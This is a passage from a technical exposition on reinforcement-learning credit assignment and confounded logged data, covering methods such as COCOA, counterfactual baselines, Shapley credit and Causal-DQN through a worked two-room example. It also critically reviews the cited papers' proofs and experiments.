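so A appears to make the penalty 67% more likely. On average this charges A with $0.3 \times 0.67 \times 10 = 2$ points, exactly the part of its underestimate that came from confounding. If the state includes the inspection, the comparison stays within the 30 skipped inspections. The controller chose A in 83.3% of those, and the penalty that always follows changes nothing, so the coefficient is $0.833/0.833 - 1 = 0$.

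This calculation treats the penalty as the same event in both rooms. If the learner identified outcomes by total reward instead, −10 would occur only after A, and its coefficient would be 0.2 even with the inspection included in the state. The coefficients for −10 and −11 would still combine to give the correct advantage, but neither alone would show that the room doesn't cause the penalty.

Meulemans and colleagues also show why conditioning on states can gain nothing over REINFORCE, the plainest policy-gradient method, which makes every action more likely in proportion to all the reward that follows. For a later reward $r$, COCOA changes the policy in the direction $\sum_a \nabla\pi(a \mid s)\,w(s,a,u)\,r$, where $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. Let $u$ be the state in which the reward arrived, and suppose every sequence of actions leads to a different state.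 That state then reveals the earlier action $a_t$ completely, so $P(a \mid s,u)$ is 1 for $a_t$ and 0 for the others. The update becomes

$$r\,\frac{\nabla\pi(a_t \mid s)}{\pi(a_t \mid s)} - r\sum_a \nabla\pi(a \mid s) = r\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t \mid s).$$

The second sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, which leaves REINFORCE. In Key-to-Door, for example, the state records whether the agent holds the key, so the state version links the key to every apple the agent collects afterwards, even though the key has no effect on collecting apples.

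The description of an outcome should include enough detail to predict the reward and as little else as possible. Meulemans and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which only the last step gives a reward and only the first action is learned. The update has the least variance when the description contains only the reward. The variance grows as the description includes more about the state, up to the variance of REINFORCE.

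On a one-dimensional Key-to-Door task with 100 steps between key and door, COCOA with exact coefficients learned to fetch the key almost immediately, as fast as a learner with perfect action values. Both of Harutyunyan and colleagues' hindsight methods barely beat REINFORCE. COCOA also did best when neural networks had to learn the coefficients. When the treasure behind the door had the same value as one kind of apple, the version of COCOA that identified outcomes by their reward got worse, but the version that used learned features of the rewarding object did not.

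The problem returns when every state in a task gives a slightly different reward, because the reward then carries as much information as the state does. The classifier also has to be trained on episodes from the current policy, and its errors bias the update.

### Subtracting luck from the return

A policy-gradient learner usually subtracts a *baseline*, such as the state's value, from the return before it adjusts the policy. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, let the baseline use information from later in the episode. In their example, Alice joins a football game with strangers and plays badly, but wins because her teammate Megan is excellent. An ordinary learner in Alice's place would become more likely to repeat all her mistakes, because its baseline could not account for Megan's skill, which nobody knew before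 the game. Alice knows how good Megan is after the game, and a baseline that includes Megan's skill would have predicted the win, so Alice's play would get almost no credit.

The baseline may include this because Alice did not cause Megan's skill. In general, let $\Phi_t$ be a summary of what the learner finds out later. If $\Phi_t$ is independent of the action $a_t$ given the state, then

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[G] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,\big(G_t - V(s_t,\Phi_t)\big)\Big],$$

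and the difference in the last bracket is on average no further from zero than with an ordinary baseline.

Suppose the learner chooses between rooms A and B by tossing a coin, and $\Phi$ records whether the penalty struck. The baseline is then −10.5 in episodes with a penalty and −0.5 in the others. Every visit to A scores 0.5 above the baseline and every visit to B scores 0.5 below it, and these differences are the true advantages. With the usual baseline of −3.5, a visit to A would be either 6.5 below the baseline or 3.5 above it, depending on whether the penalty struck. Once the baselines that use $\Phi$ are accurate, the learner can find out from one visit to each room what otherwise took about 170 visits to each.

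Mesnard and colleagues train a network to produce $\Phi$ from the whole episode, so that $\Phi$ helps predict the return. A second network predicts the action from $\Phi$, and the first is penalized whenever those predictions are better than the policy's own probabilities. The penalty is essential because if $\Phi$ reveals the action, the baseline also predicts the action's own effect and subtracts it, which makes every outcome look like chance to the learner. They call this a form of learned helplessness.

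The first test was a one-step task in which the agent must match a number between −10 and 10. Adding noise to the reward ruined the ordinary policy gradient but hardly affected the new method. With very little noise the new method did slightly worse, because some information about the action had leaked into $\Phi$. Weakening the penalty for leaks made it much worse.

Another experiment used a version of Key-to-Door in which all the apples in an episode share a value of either 1 or 10, while opening the door always gives a reward of 1. A standard learner took about three billion steps to learn to open the door 80% of the time. The new method solved the task quickly and reliably over ten runs. When apples were always worth 1, both methods succeeded, but those of Harutyunyan and colleagues struggled even to collect the apples.

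In the two-room log, a skipped inspection suggests that the controller chose A, so the penalty for leaks would tend to exclude the inspection from $\Phi$. Mesnard and colleagues also give a version of their estimator for information that depends on the action, which multiplies the baseline by $\pi(a \mid s)/P(a \mid s,\Phi)$. With the inspection as $\Phi$, this version gives A an average advantage of −1.5, the same wrong figure as the raw log. The proof that it is unbiased assumes that no hidden variable influenced the choice of action.

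### Replaying an episode with the same luck

A *structural causal model* makes the idea of "the same luck" exact. It writes every variable as a fixed function of its causes and a noise term:

$$a_t = \pi(s_t, \epsilon_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, u_t), \qquad r_t = \rho(s_t, a_t, w_t).$$

The noise terms $\epsilon_t$, $u_t$ and $w_t$ contain all the randomness. To find out what would have happened under another action, we infer the noise from the recorded episode, change the action and run the equations forward with the same noise.

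Counterfactuals are hard to estimate because many causal models can fit the same data. Imagine a casino with two tables, each of which pays out on the toss of a fair coin. In one model a single coin serves both tables, and in another each table has its own. Both models predict the same winnings for every way of playing, so we can't distinguish them from any record of play. But if a gambler has just won at the first table, the single-coin model implies that they would certainly have won at the second table instead, while the separate-coin model implies an even chance.

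This ambiguity need not bias training. *Look Back* proposes a learner that simulates several replays of each episode with the same noise but different actions, and uses the average return of the other replays as each one's baseline. The paper proves that any causal model that matches the task's probabilities gives the right policy update on average, as long as the replays are exact under that model, so the choice of model affects only the update's variance.

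It also defines luck precisely. Let $V(u)$ be the average return over the policy's actions when the environment's noise is $u$. Luck, $\sigma_{\text{luck}}$, is the standard deviation of $V(u)$. A second quantity, $\sigma_{\text{inter}}$, measures how much the effect of an action changes with the noise. With $m$ variants per episode, replaying the same noise is sure to give less variance than drawing new noise if

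$$\sigma_{\text{luck}} \ge \left(1+\sqrt{m+4}\right)\sigma_{\text{inter}}.$$

For $m = 4$, luck must be at least about 3.8 times the interaction. The two rooms easily meet this condition because B yields 1 less whether or not the penalty occurs, which makes the interaction zero.

The *Look Back* method also did well in a browser game where a dinosaur jumps over cacti. Its policies hit 3.3% of obstacles on average, compared with 7.3% for the same kind of learner with fresh noise. The standard deviations over fifteen runs were 0.4 and 14.2 percentage points, so a few failed runs probably explain much of the gap between the averages. With a learned model in place of the real game, the hit rates were 3.8% and 7.9%.

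### Dividing an outcome among many actions

Changing one action at a time doesn't show how to divide credit among actions that were needed together. Suppose an agent takes a key, opens a door and earns a reward of 1. If it had skipped either action, it would have earned nothing, so each appears to deserve the full reward. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, from July 2026, solves this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result among players.

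The method first chooses a baseline policy, which supplies the alternative actions. For any set $Z$ of the $T$ actions in an episode, it replaces those actions with the baseline's choices and replays the episode. If the original return was $Y$ and the replay gives $Y^Z$, the set contributed $f(Z) = Y - Y^Z$. The credit for action $t$ is

$$\phi_t = \sum_{Z \not\ni t} \frac{|Z|!\,(T-|Z|-1)!}{T!}\,\big[f(Z \cup \{t\}) - f(Z)\big].$$

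This weighting is equivalent to replacing the actions one by one in random order and averaging the drop in return when action $t$ is replaced. If the baseline neither takes the key nor opens the door, replacing the first of these two actions lowers the return by 1 and replacing the second lowers it no further, so each gets a credit of 0.5. The credits always add up to the difference between the actual return and the return with every action replaced.

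In a two-room episode, an agent skips the inspection and enters room A, for a return of −10. The baseline is to inspect and then enter room B, for a return of −1. Skipping the inspection gets a credit of −10, and entering A gets +1. These credits sum to −9, the difference between the actual return and the baseline's.

The paper sets out four criteria for causal credit:

- *Admissibility*: an action that did not affect the outcome gets zero.
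- *Power*: an action that did affect it gets something other than zero.
- *Normality*: for the same effect, an action gets more credit when the alternative it is compared with was more probable.
- *Effect scaling*: against the same baseline, a larger effect earns more credit.

The paper claims to prove that Shapley credit meets all four conditions, but the proof for power overlooks contributions that cancel. Suppose an agent earns 1 if its two actions match. It always plays 1 and 1, and the baseline always plays 0 and 0. Replacing one action with the baseline's loses the reward, and replacing both restores it. Each action therefore contributes +1 in one order and −1 in the other, which averages to zero credit, even though changing that action alone would have changed the result.

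An episode with $T$ actions has $2^T$ possible sets, so the method samples them, favouring very small and very large ones. One replay updates the estimates for all $T$ actions. The full learner, φ-PPO, trains PPO with these credits as rewards. It also stores past episodes and revisits those in which some action had a large credit.

### Does the redistribution preserve the best policy?

According to the paper's main theorem, the best policy for the original rewards is also the best for the Shapley credits. But during training, the baseline is the learner's own policy, so the expected total credit is the policy's average return minus itself, which is zero for every policy. The theorem therefore fails as a claim about which policy earns the most credit. It can hold only for the updates, with the baseline fixed at the current policy while the learner computes each one.

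Even then, the proof covers an episode's total credit, not each action's credit. In a two-step task, for example, suppose the first action leads to either a skill branch or a luck branch. On the skill branch, the right second action earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0. On the luck branch, a coin flip decides the reward. If the learner acts at random, the right action on the skill branch has an advantage of 0.5. Its average Shapley credit is only 0.375, because in a quarter of the comparisons the replay has already moved to the luck branch, where the second action doesn't affect the reward.

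The credit still has the right sign, so a learner with a separate entry for every state would update each entry in the right direction. In a neural network, states share parameters, so the reweighting could change the overall direction of the update.

### SkillLuck and Combinatorial Lock

SkillLuck is a 100-step version of the same task. The first action selects the skill branch or the luck branch, and the actions in the middle do nothing. The last action decides the reward on the skill branch, while a coin toss decides it at step 2 on the luck branch. With the right last action, the skill branch is worth about twice as much as the luck branch. The paper compared φ-PPO with PPO, REINFORCE and eight credit assignment methods, including RUDDER and the three methods described above, over 50 runs per setting. A run counted as a success if the learner chose the best action more than 90% of the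 time in every state that mattered, for 200 episodes in a row.

Without noise, several older methods did as well as φ-PPO or better. When every reward had noise with a standard deviation of 3, φ-PPO beat them all, and PPO and REINFORCE failed. In a related 100-step task, only the first action mattered and the noise had a standard deviation of 10. On this task, φ-PPO succeeded in every run, REINFORCE in about 58% and PPO in about 5%.

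Combinatorial Lock tests delay. The agent must choose correctly at every one of $T$ positions to earn 1 at the end, and each position also offers a shortcut that ends the episode with slightly less than half the value. Every run started with one perfect episode in memory, so the agent had to learn from a success rather than find one. Only φ-PPO with its prioritised memory kept working beyond 10 positions, and all the older methods had collapsed by 15. Removing either the Shapley credits or the memory made φ-PPO fail. Its performance also declined on the longest locks, because a replay with random replacements rarely gets through all the positions.

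These gains are measured in episodes, which leaves out the replays. In SkillLuck, one extra replay per episode doubled the simulation, but φ-PPO needed at most a quarter as many episodes, so it still used less simulation overall. In Combinatorial Lock, it used sixteen replays per episode and no longer used less simulation in total. φ-PPO also needs a simulator that can return to earlier states, which the older methods did not use. A fairer comparison would be with a simpler learner that uses the same replays to estimate advantages directly. All the training tasks were small, and the paper leaves Atari games and simulated robots to future work.

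### How much luck the replay keeps

The published replay procedure keeps only part of the original luck, despite the phrase "fixed noise". It reuses a recorded reward and next state only if the replay is in the same state as the original episode and takes the same action. Otherwise it draws new ones. The justification is an assumption that the noise for one state-action pair is independent of the noise for any other, as if the casino's two tables used separate coins.

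The paper's coin example contradicts this. An agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number, plus 100 if a coin lands heads. The paper gives the action a credit of 1 with no variance, which is correct if the coin's result stays fixed. But the published procedure tosses the coin again when the action changes. If the agent chose 1 and the coin landed heads, a replay with 0 returns either 100 or 0, for a difference of 1 or 101. If the coin landed tails, the difference is 1 or −99.

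This also casts doubt on the paper's explanation of the benchmark results, which is that φ-PPO handles noise well because the noise cancels between the episode and its replay. In SkillLuck, changing the first action, the most important decision, moves the replay to the other branch. Every state there is different and the procedure redraws every later reward, so almost no noise cancels. Either the experiments held more noise fixed than the procedure describes, or the gain came from something else.

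On the luck branch, replaying the episode with a different action at step 2 also means tossing the coin again. The original action, though irrelevant, therefore gets credit after a win and blame after a loss. Its credit is zero only when averaged over many episodes, which is already true of the ordinary advantage.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* defends using independent noise on the grounds that any task has an equivalent causal model with such noise and the same best policy. The theorem in *Look Back* supports this for average updates, but the variance still depends on the model, and independent noise loses most of the variance reduction that replaying was meant to bring. The problem is bigger for an auditor who wants to know why a particular episode went badly, because the answer depends on an assumption that cannot be checked against data.

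A simulator with controllable random numbers avoids some of this. It can replay the two rooms with the same skipped inspection and show that B would have returned −11. If the simulator's state omits the inspection and it redraws the outcome, B returns −4 on average, and the replay attributes the difference of 6 to A.

### Splitting a return into skill and luck

In an environment without randomness, as explained earlier, a return is the starting value plus the advantages of the actions taken. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* describes a 2024 method by Pan and Schölkopf that adds a term for chance at each step. Without discounting, the term is

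$$B(s,a,s') = v^\pi(s') - \mathbb{E}[v^\pi(S') \mid s,a].$$

The advantages are skill. $B$ is luck, the amount by which the next state is better or worse than expected. Suppose someone else skips the inspection in 30% of episodes, the state records this, and the learner then tosses a coin for the room:

| Episode | Starting value | Luck | Skill | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped, then A | −3.5 | −7 | +0.5 | −10 |
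| Skipped, then B | −3.5 | −7 | −0.5 | −11 |
| Done, then A | −3.5 | +3 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Done, then B | −3.5 | +3 | −0.5 | −1 |

If the learner makes the inspection decision itself and skips just as often, the numbers stay the same, but the −7 is now the advantage of skipping and counts as skill. Luck here means any part of the outcome that the chosen action did not determine. Mesnard and colleagues make the same point about time: when a learner assigns credit to one action, even its own later actions count as chance.

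*Quantile credit assignment* measures luck by a return's rank and compares the return with what the other actions would have returned at the same rank. Suppose the learner chooses between rooms A and B by coin toss. A return of −10 falls in the worst 30% of A's returns, and the worst 30% of B's returns are −11. A's credit is then −10 minus the average of the two, or +0.5. The method needs no simulator, but it again makes an assumption about the noise, namely that good luck in one room means good luck in the other.

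### Compared with what?

Credit depends on the baseline, as the DoorKey example showed. The learner's current policy is a natural baseline for training, because the credit then shows how to improve on present behaviour. This credit also shrinks as the policy settles. For example, a learner that always inspects gets no credit for inspecting, because replacing that action with its usual one changes nothing.

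When the baseline is the learner's own policy, the learner that now always enters B gets zero credit for that choice, and its advantage for B is also zero. A baseline that always enters A gives B a credit of −1, which reveals the loss. An auditor checking for persistent avoidance therefore needs a baseline that enters the avoided state.

The learner also needs some way to find out what happens in room A. Harutyunyan and colleagues' hindsight ratio and COCOA's coefficient both divide by the probability of the action, which is zero for A, and their classifiers have no new visits to A to learn from. Mesnard and colleagues' baseline can only correct the returns the learner receives. A replay is the only method here that can compare B with A without a new visit, and only if its model of room A is right.

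## Correcting for causes the learner cannot see

Reward redistribution and hindsight credit both attributed the poor outcomes to room A when the log omitted the inspection, because they learn from the same misleading comparison as the plain averages. Correcting the estimate requires outside information, which can be a record of the hidden cause, two imperfect proxies for it, a limit on the size of its effect, or just the range of possible rewards. Methods that need less information reach weaker conclusions, and the weakest cannot determine which room is better.

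### The confounded decision process

A Markov decision process is the usual model of the learning loop and has the Markov property described earlier. A *confounded Markov decision process* adds a hidden variable $u_t$ that affects the logged action as well as what follows. In the version that Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, work with, the environment draws $u_t$ afresh at every step and three functions produce the rest:

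$$a_t = f_A(s_t,u_t), \qquad r_t = f_R(s_t,a_t,u_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = f_S(s_t,a_t,u_t).$$

The log contains the states, actions and rewards but not $u_t$. Observing an action means recording what $f_A$ produced, while setting it, written $do(a)$ as before, replaces $f_A$ with a policy that sees only $s_t$. The expected rewards in the two cases are

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid s,a] = \sum_u \mathbb{E}[r \mid s,a,u]\,P(u \mid s,a), \qquad \mathbb{E}[r \mid s,do(a)] = \sum_u \mathbb{E}[r \mid s,a,u]\,P(u \mid s).$$

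The two averages differ only in their weights. In the two-room example, let the state be the corridor outside the rooms and let $u$ record whether the controller skipped the inspection. Skipped inspections make up 50% of the logged visits to A, which gives the earlier −5, but 30% of all episodes, which gives −3.

In longer tasks, the error passes from one value estimate to the next. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives the example of an owner deciding when to replace an engine. Each engine has a hidden grade, equally likely to be good or bad. A bad grade raises a low-mileage engine's chance of degrading from 30% to 70%, and the owner's chance of keeping it from 25% to 75%. Of the engines the owner kept, 60% degraded, but only 50% would degrade if the owner kept every engine. A learner that plans with the 60% figure estimates the long-run value of a good replacement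 policy at 4.74, when the true value is 5.34.

A hidden variable that doesn't affect the logged action is less of a problem. The learner may lack information that would help it act better, but its averages for each action are still correct. Rawat contrasts this with confounding, where standard estimators give biased results with no sign of the bias.

### How confounding enters a learner's own data

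A learner's own data are free of confounding if it chooses actions using only the recorded state. Confounding usually arises when the learner uses a log of decisions made by someone who knew more than the log records, such as a doctor who could see how frail a patient looked.

A learner can also confound its own data if it acts on a memory that its value estimates leave out. Suppose it tosses a coin at the start of each episode. On heads it skips the inspection and goes to A, and on tails it inspects and goes to B. A value table that records only the room will show −10 for A and −1 for B. Adding the inspection to the table exposes the confounding but doesn't correct it, because the data contain no visit to A after an inspection.

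Stored experience can have the same effect. If early versions of the policy often skipped the inspection and preferred A, while later versions inspect and prefer B, pooling all the episodes makes A look worse than it is. The policy version is a confounder here, as is a human operator who overrides the learner when something looks wrong. It therefore helps to record everything that influenced each action, the probability the policy gave it, and whether anyone overrode it.

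### Adjusting for a recorded cause

If the log does include the confounder, or another variable $z$ that blocks its path to the action, the learner can compare actions within each value of $z$ and then average over how common those values are:

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid do(a)] = \sum_z \mathbb{E}[G \mid a,z]\,P(z).$$

This is *backdoor adjustment*. For the rooms, the weights are the 30% of episodes with a skipped inspection and the 70% without:

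$$\text{A: } 0.3 \times (-10) + 0.7 \times 0 = -3, \qquad \text{B: } 0.3 \times (-11) + 0.7 \times (-1) = -4.$$

The learner can get the same answer by weighting each episode by one over the probability of the action taken, given whether the inspection was skipped. The controller entered A after 25 of 30 skipped inspections, so each of those episodes gets a weight of $30/25 = 1.2$. With that weight, the 25 penalties of 10 total −300 over a hundred episodes, or −3 on average. Using the overall probability of 50% would make every weight 2 and the average −5 again. Rawat makes the same point about importance sampling, the standard way to reweight logged data for a new policy. Importance sampling is biased here because it uses the probability of the action given only the recorded state.

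Lateness would also work as $z$ if, as before, nothing else links the inspection to the room. Suppose the controller is late in half of all episodes. When late, it skips 55% of inspections and takes A 90% of the time. When punctual, it skips 5% and takes A 10% of the time. These figures reproduce the log. The average return from A is then −5.5 when the controller is late and −0.5 when it is punctual, for an overall average of −3. The returns from B are −6.5 and −1.5, for an overall average of −4.

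The confounder has to be in the training data, but the finished policy doesn't need it. Statisticians use the term *runtime confounding* for cases where a confounder is recorded during training but unavailable in use. *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (2026) gives a method for learning policies in such cases. It uses a doubly robust estimator, which combines a model of the outcome with a model of the logged action's probability and stays correct if either model is right. Rawat tested only the case where the outcome model is wrong, using a simulation with 1,000 logged decisions. With an important term left out of the outcome model, an estimate based on that model alone was biased by −0.072, while the doubly robust estimate was off by 0.002.

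### Proxies, instruments and mediators

When nobody recorded the confounder, two noisy measurements of it can sometimes take its place. The first measurement, $w_1$, may have no link to the return except through the confounder and the action. The second, $w_2$, may have no link to the action or to the first measurement except through the confounder. The learner looks for a *bridge function* $h$ that satisfies

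$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid a,w_1] = \sum_{w_2} h(w_2,a)\,P(w_2 \mid a,w_1),$$

and then estimates the effect of the action as

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid do(a)] = \sum_{w_2} h(w_2,a)\,P(w_2).$$

Suppose two sensors try to detect a skipped inspection. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated to each other and to everything else. Among the visits to A, the average return is −8 when the first sensor reports a skip and −2 when it doesn't. The second sensor reports a skip in 68% of the first group and 32% of the second. The bridge function therefore has to solve

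$$0.68\,h_1 + 0.32\,h_0 = -8, \qquad 0.32\,h_1 + 0.68\,h_0 = -2,$$

where $h_1$ applies when the second sensor reports a skip and $h_0$ when it doesn't. The solution is $h_1 = -13.33$ and $h_0 = 3.33$. Neither number is a possible return, because they also compensate for the sensor's mistakes. The second sensor reports a skip in 38% of all episodes, so the estimate for A is $0.38 \times (-13.33) + 0.62 \times 3.33 = -3$. The same steps give −4 for B.

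The learner needs both sensors. If it adjusted for one sensor as though that were the true inspection record, it would get −4.28 for A and −2.34 for B, which is still the wrong order. The sensor would have to be right about 96% of the time to put A ahead. This is a reason for caution about *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which reports that a policy using a single noisy proxy kept its advantage as confounding grew stronger. The noise in that simulated dosing task had a standard deviation of only 0.1, and the comparison policy ignored the proxy.

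Weak proxies also require far more data. With sensors that are right 60% of the time, $h_1$ and $h_0$ would be 50 apart instead of 17, so sampling error would affect the estimate much more. Proxy methods can still work well in simulations. Rawat describes a simulation by Bennett and Kallus in which doctors treating sepsis know whether a patient has diabetes, but the records only partly show it. Earlier and current clinical observations served as the two proxies. The method ranked treatment policies correctly in 82% to 100% of tests in which ordinary estimators failed.

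An *instrument* is a variable that affects the outcome only by shifting the action. Suppose the door to A sticks on randomly chosen days, so that the controller enters A in 40% of episodes on those days and 60% on others. The average return is −3.6 when the door sticks and −3.4 when it doesn't. Dividing the difference in returns by the difference in visit rates gives $0.2/0.2 = 1$, the true advantage of A over B. In a hospital example that Rawat cites, the instrument is travel time to a specialist unit, which influences whether a newborn is admitted there. Travel time would not be a valid instrument if long journeys also harmed the babies directly.

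A *mediator* is a recorded variable through which the action has its whole effect on the outcome, such as a marketing message that a price promotion triggers. If the confounder doesn't affect the mediator directly, the learner can estimate how the action changes the mediator and how the mediator changes the outcome, then combine the two estimates.

Rawat compared these methods in a simulated shop that met the assumptions of all of them. The error of the ordinary estimate grew with the strength of the confounding. Backdoor adjustment and the mediator method removed this error, while the instrument and proxy methods left little bias but gave more variable estimates. The simulation confirms that the methods work when their assumptions hold, but in practice it is usually impossible to tell from the log alone whether they do.

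### Limiting the strength of the hidden cause

*Sensitivity analysis* replaces the missing variable with an assumption about how much it could have influenced the action. The marginal sensitivity model does this with a number $\Lambda \ge 1$ that limits how far the hidden variable can change the odds of an action:

$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \le \frac{P(a \mid s,u)\,/\,(1-P(a \mid s,u))}{P(a \mid s)\,/\,(1-P(a \mid s))} \le \Lambda.$$

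With $\Lambda = 1$ there is no confounding. In the two-room log, the overall odds of entering A are 1 to 1. The odds are 5 to 1 after a skipped inspection and 5 to 9 after a completed one, so $\Lambda$ must be at least 5 to allow for these odds.

To find the possible range for A, the learner reweights the logged visits. Each visit has a weight of one over the unknown probability $P(\text{A} \mid u)$. The limit keeps these weights between $1 + 1/\Lambda$ and $1 + \Lambda$, and their average has to be 2, because half of all episodes went to A. Giving the penalised visits as much weight as possible produces the lowest value for A, and giving them as little as possible produces the highest. The results for both rooms are:

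| Limit $\Lambda$ | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | −2 |
| 2 | −6.25 to −3.75 | −2.5 to −1.75 |
| 3 | −6.67 to −3.33 | −3 to −1.67 |
| 5 | −7 to −3 | −4 to −1.6 |
| None | −7.5 to −2.5 | −6.5 to −1.5 |

For $\Lambda$ up to about 3.4, the intervals don't overlap and B appears certain to be better. An analyst who chose $\Lambda = 3$ would therefore be confident in the wrong conclusion. At $\Lambda = 5$, the true values of −3 and −4 are at the ends of their intervals.

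*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises trusting an estimate when the range is narrow and collecting more data when it is wide. That advice depends on the chosen limit being large enough, and no one can check this from the log. For the rooms, the threshold of 3.4 is more useful, because someone who knows the controller can judge whether lateness might change its odds of entering A by that much.

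Rawat describes work by Namkoong and others that uses a related number, $\Gamma$, to limit how much the odds of choosing an action at each decision can differ between two values of the hidden variable. If every decision may be confounded, the ranges widen exponentially with the number of decisions. In applications to sepsis treatment and a trial with autistic children, they became uninformative at a $\Gamma$ of about 1.5. When only one chosen decision could be confounded, some conclusions held for values above 5. In the two-room example, $\Gamma$ is 9.

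Kallus and Zhou, in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020), address tasks with no fixed end. They compare how often a policy would visit each state with how often that state appears in the log, which avoids multiplying a long series of weights. According to Rawat, their bounds are sharp, meaning that the same assumptions cannot justify a narrower range. Kallus and Zhou assume that, given the current state, the hidden variable is unrelated to anything that happened earlier. This rules out many delayed effects. For example, if a skipped inspection causes a penalty twenty steps later and no recorded state shows that it was skipped, the hidden cause persists for all twenty steps, which violates the assumption.

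Later work builds sensitivity limits into learning. Bruns-Smith, whose method Rawat also describes, subtracts a worst-case term from each step's value target. In hospital records of sepsis patients, setting the limit between 1.4 and 2.5 shifted the recommended treatment from fluids towards drugs that raise blood pressure. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) proves sharp bounds that hold for almost all recorded situations at once, which is necessary because a policy has to choose in every situation.

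### Bounds from the range of rewards

It is possible to drop the limit on the hidden cause as well. *Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming* (2026) credits Charles Manski with the first such bounds, in 1990. When the controller chose action $a$, the log shows what happened. When it chose something else, the return from $a$ could have been anything between the lowest and highest possible values, $g_{\min}$ and $g_{\max}$. Therefore

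$$P(a)\,\mathbb{E}[G \mid a] + (1-P(a))\,g_{\min} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[G \mid do(a)] \;\le\; P(a)\,\mathbb{E}[G \mid a] + (1-P(a))\,g_{\max}.$$

Returns from A lie between −10 and 0, and returns from B between −11 and −1. The lower bound for A is $0.5 \times (-5) + 0.5 \times (-10) = -7.5$, and the upper bound is $0.5 \times (-5) + 0 = -2.5$. For B the bounds are −6.5 and −1.5. Each interval contains the corresponding true value, but the intervals overlap so much that the log doesn't show which room is better.

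More data would locate the ends of the intervals more precisely but would not narrow them, because their width depends only on how often the controller chose another action. The formula also implies that if two actions have the same range of possible returns, their intervals touch or overlap. Bounds of this kind can therefore never prove that one action is better than another in a single decision.

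A learner still has to choose, and a common rule is to pick the action with the best worst case. Here the learner picks B, because −6.5 is better than −7.5, and keeps avoiding A. This avoidance reinforces itself. If the learner adds fifty new episodes in B, each with a return of −1, to the hundred in the log, A's share of the data falls to a third. A's lower bound falls to −8.3, while B's rises to −4.7. For a room that never appears in the log, the interval is the entire range of possible returns.

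### A deep Q-network trained on the worst case

Li and colleagues turned these bounds into a learning algorithm. A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that estimates the value of every action in a state. Their version, Causal-DQN, estimates a lower bound on the best achievable value instead:

$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = P(a \mid s)\Big(\tilde r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde P(s' \mid s,a)\max_{a'}\underline{Q}(s',a')\Big) + \big(1-P(a \mid s)\big)\Big(r_{\min} + \gamma \min_{s'}\max_{a'}\underline{Q}(s',a')\Big).$$

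The averages $\tilde r$ and $\tilde P$ are computed directly from the log. The first part of the update covers the occasions when the demonstrator, the agent that produced the log, chose $a$. The second part covers the other occasions and assumes the lowest possible reward followed by the worst possible next state. Li and colleagues prove that repeated updates converge to a single solution and that this solution never exceeds the true value.

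In training, each logged step updates the estimates for all actions. The action the demonstrator took gets the usual target, and every other action gets the worst-case target. The algorithm approximates the worst next state by sampling states and taking the one with the lowest estimated value.

To test this, the researchers created confounded versions of twelve Atari games. They used a strong pre-trained agent as the demonstrator and mapped which parts of the screen influenced its decisions. They hid some of those parts from the learners, while the demonstrator could still see everything. In Pong, they hid the score and the opponent's side. The demonstrator tends to aim at the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so a learner that can't see the opponent overrates shots to the centre. In Qbert, they hid colour by giving the learners a greyscale picture.

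Each learner trained for a million steps, with five runs per game. The table shows some of the average scores:

| Game | Hidden from the learner | Demonstrator | DQN playing for itself | DQN on the demonstrator's data | Causal-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent, score | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Boxing | Right half of the ring, score, clock | 89.0 | −0.6 | −9.8 | 71.5 |
| Gopher | Tunnel, score | 5,481 | 289 | 752 | 7,327 |
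| Breakout | Score, lives | 219 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 131 |
| Seaquest | Score, lives | 1,412 | 237 | 282 | 980 |

Causal-DQN's score, divided by the demonstrator's score in each game, averaged 1.04 over the twelve games. The two DQNs in the table averaged 0.13 and 0.10, and a version with an LSTM memory averaged 0.09. Causal-DQN outscored the demonstrator in seven games.

The gap is large, but confounding probably explains only part of it. The DQN that played for itself had no confounded data, and Li and colleagues report that it usually starts to improve after about three million steps. Its low scores therefore reflect a short training period. In Breakout and several other games, the researchers hid only the score and the remaining lives, which they say should not matter much to good play, yet the DQN trained on the demonstrator's data still failed. Ordinary Q-learning also often fails on fixed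 data because it overestimates actions the data rarely contain. In Rawat's simulation of offline learning for pricing, a method of this type reached only 17% to 27% of the best possible value, while copying the logged behaviour reached 95% to 97%.

Copying may also explain much of Causal-DQN's success. If $w$ stands for the worst-case target and $\tilde Q(s,a)$ for the first bracket in the formula, the bound becomes

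$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = w + P(a \mid s)\,\big[\tilde Q(s,a) - w\big].$$

The learner therefore prefers actions that the demonstrator chose often. This is a good strategy when the demonstrator is skilled, with or without confounding, but it can fail when the demonstrator is poor. If the two-room controller had entered A in 80% of episodes, with the same average returns, the worst cases would have been −6 for A and −9.2 for B, and the rule would have picked A simply because the controller usually went there. The experiments did not include a learner that only imitates the demonstrator, which is needed to separate the two explanations.

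The games also don't match the theory exactly. The proof assumes the environment draws the hidden variable afresh at every step, but an opponent's position in Pong carries over from one frame to the next. The detailed version of the algorithm also replaces some of the demonstrator's actions with random ones, so the data are not purely observational.

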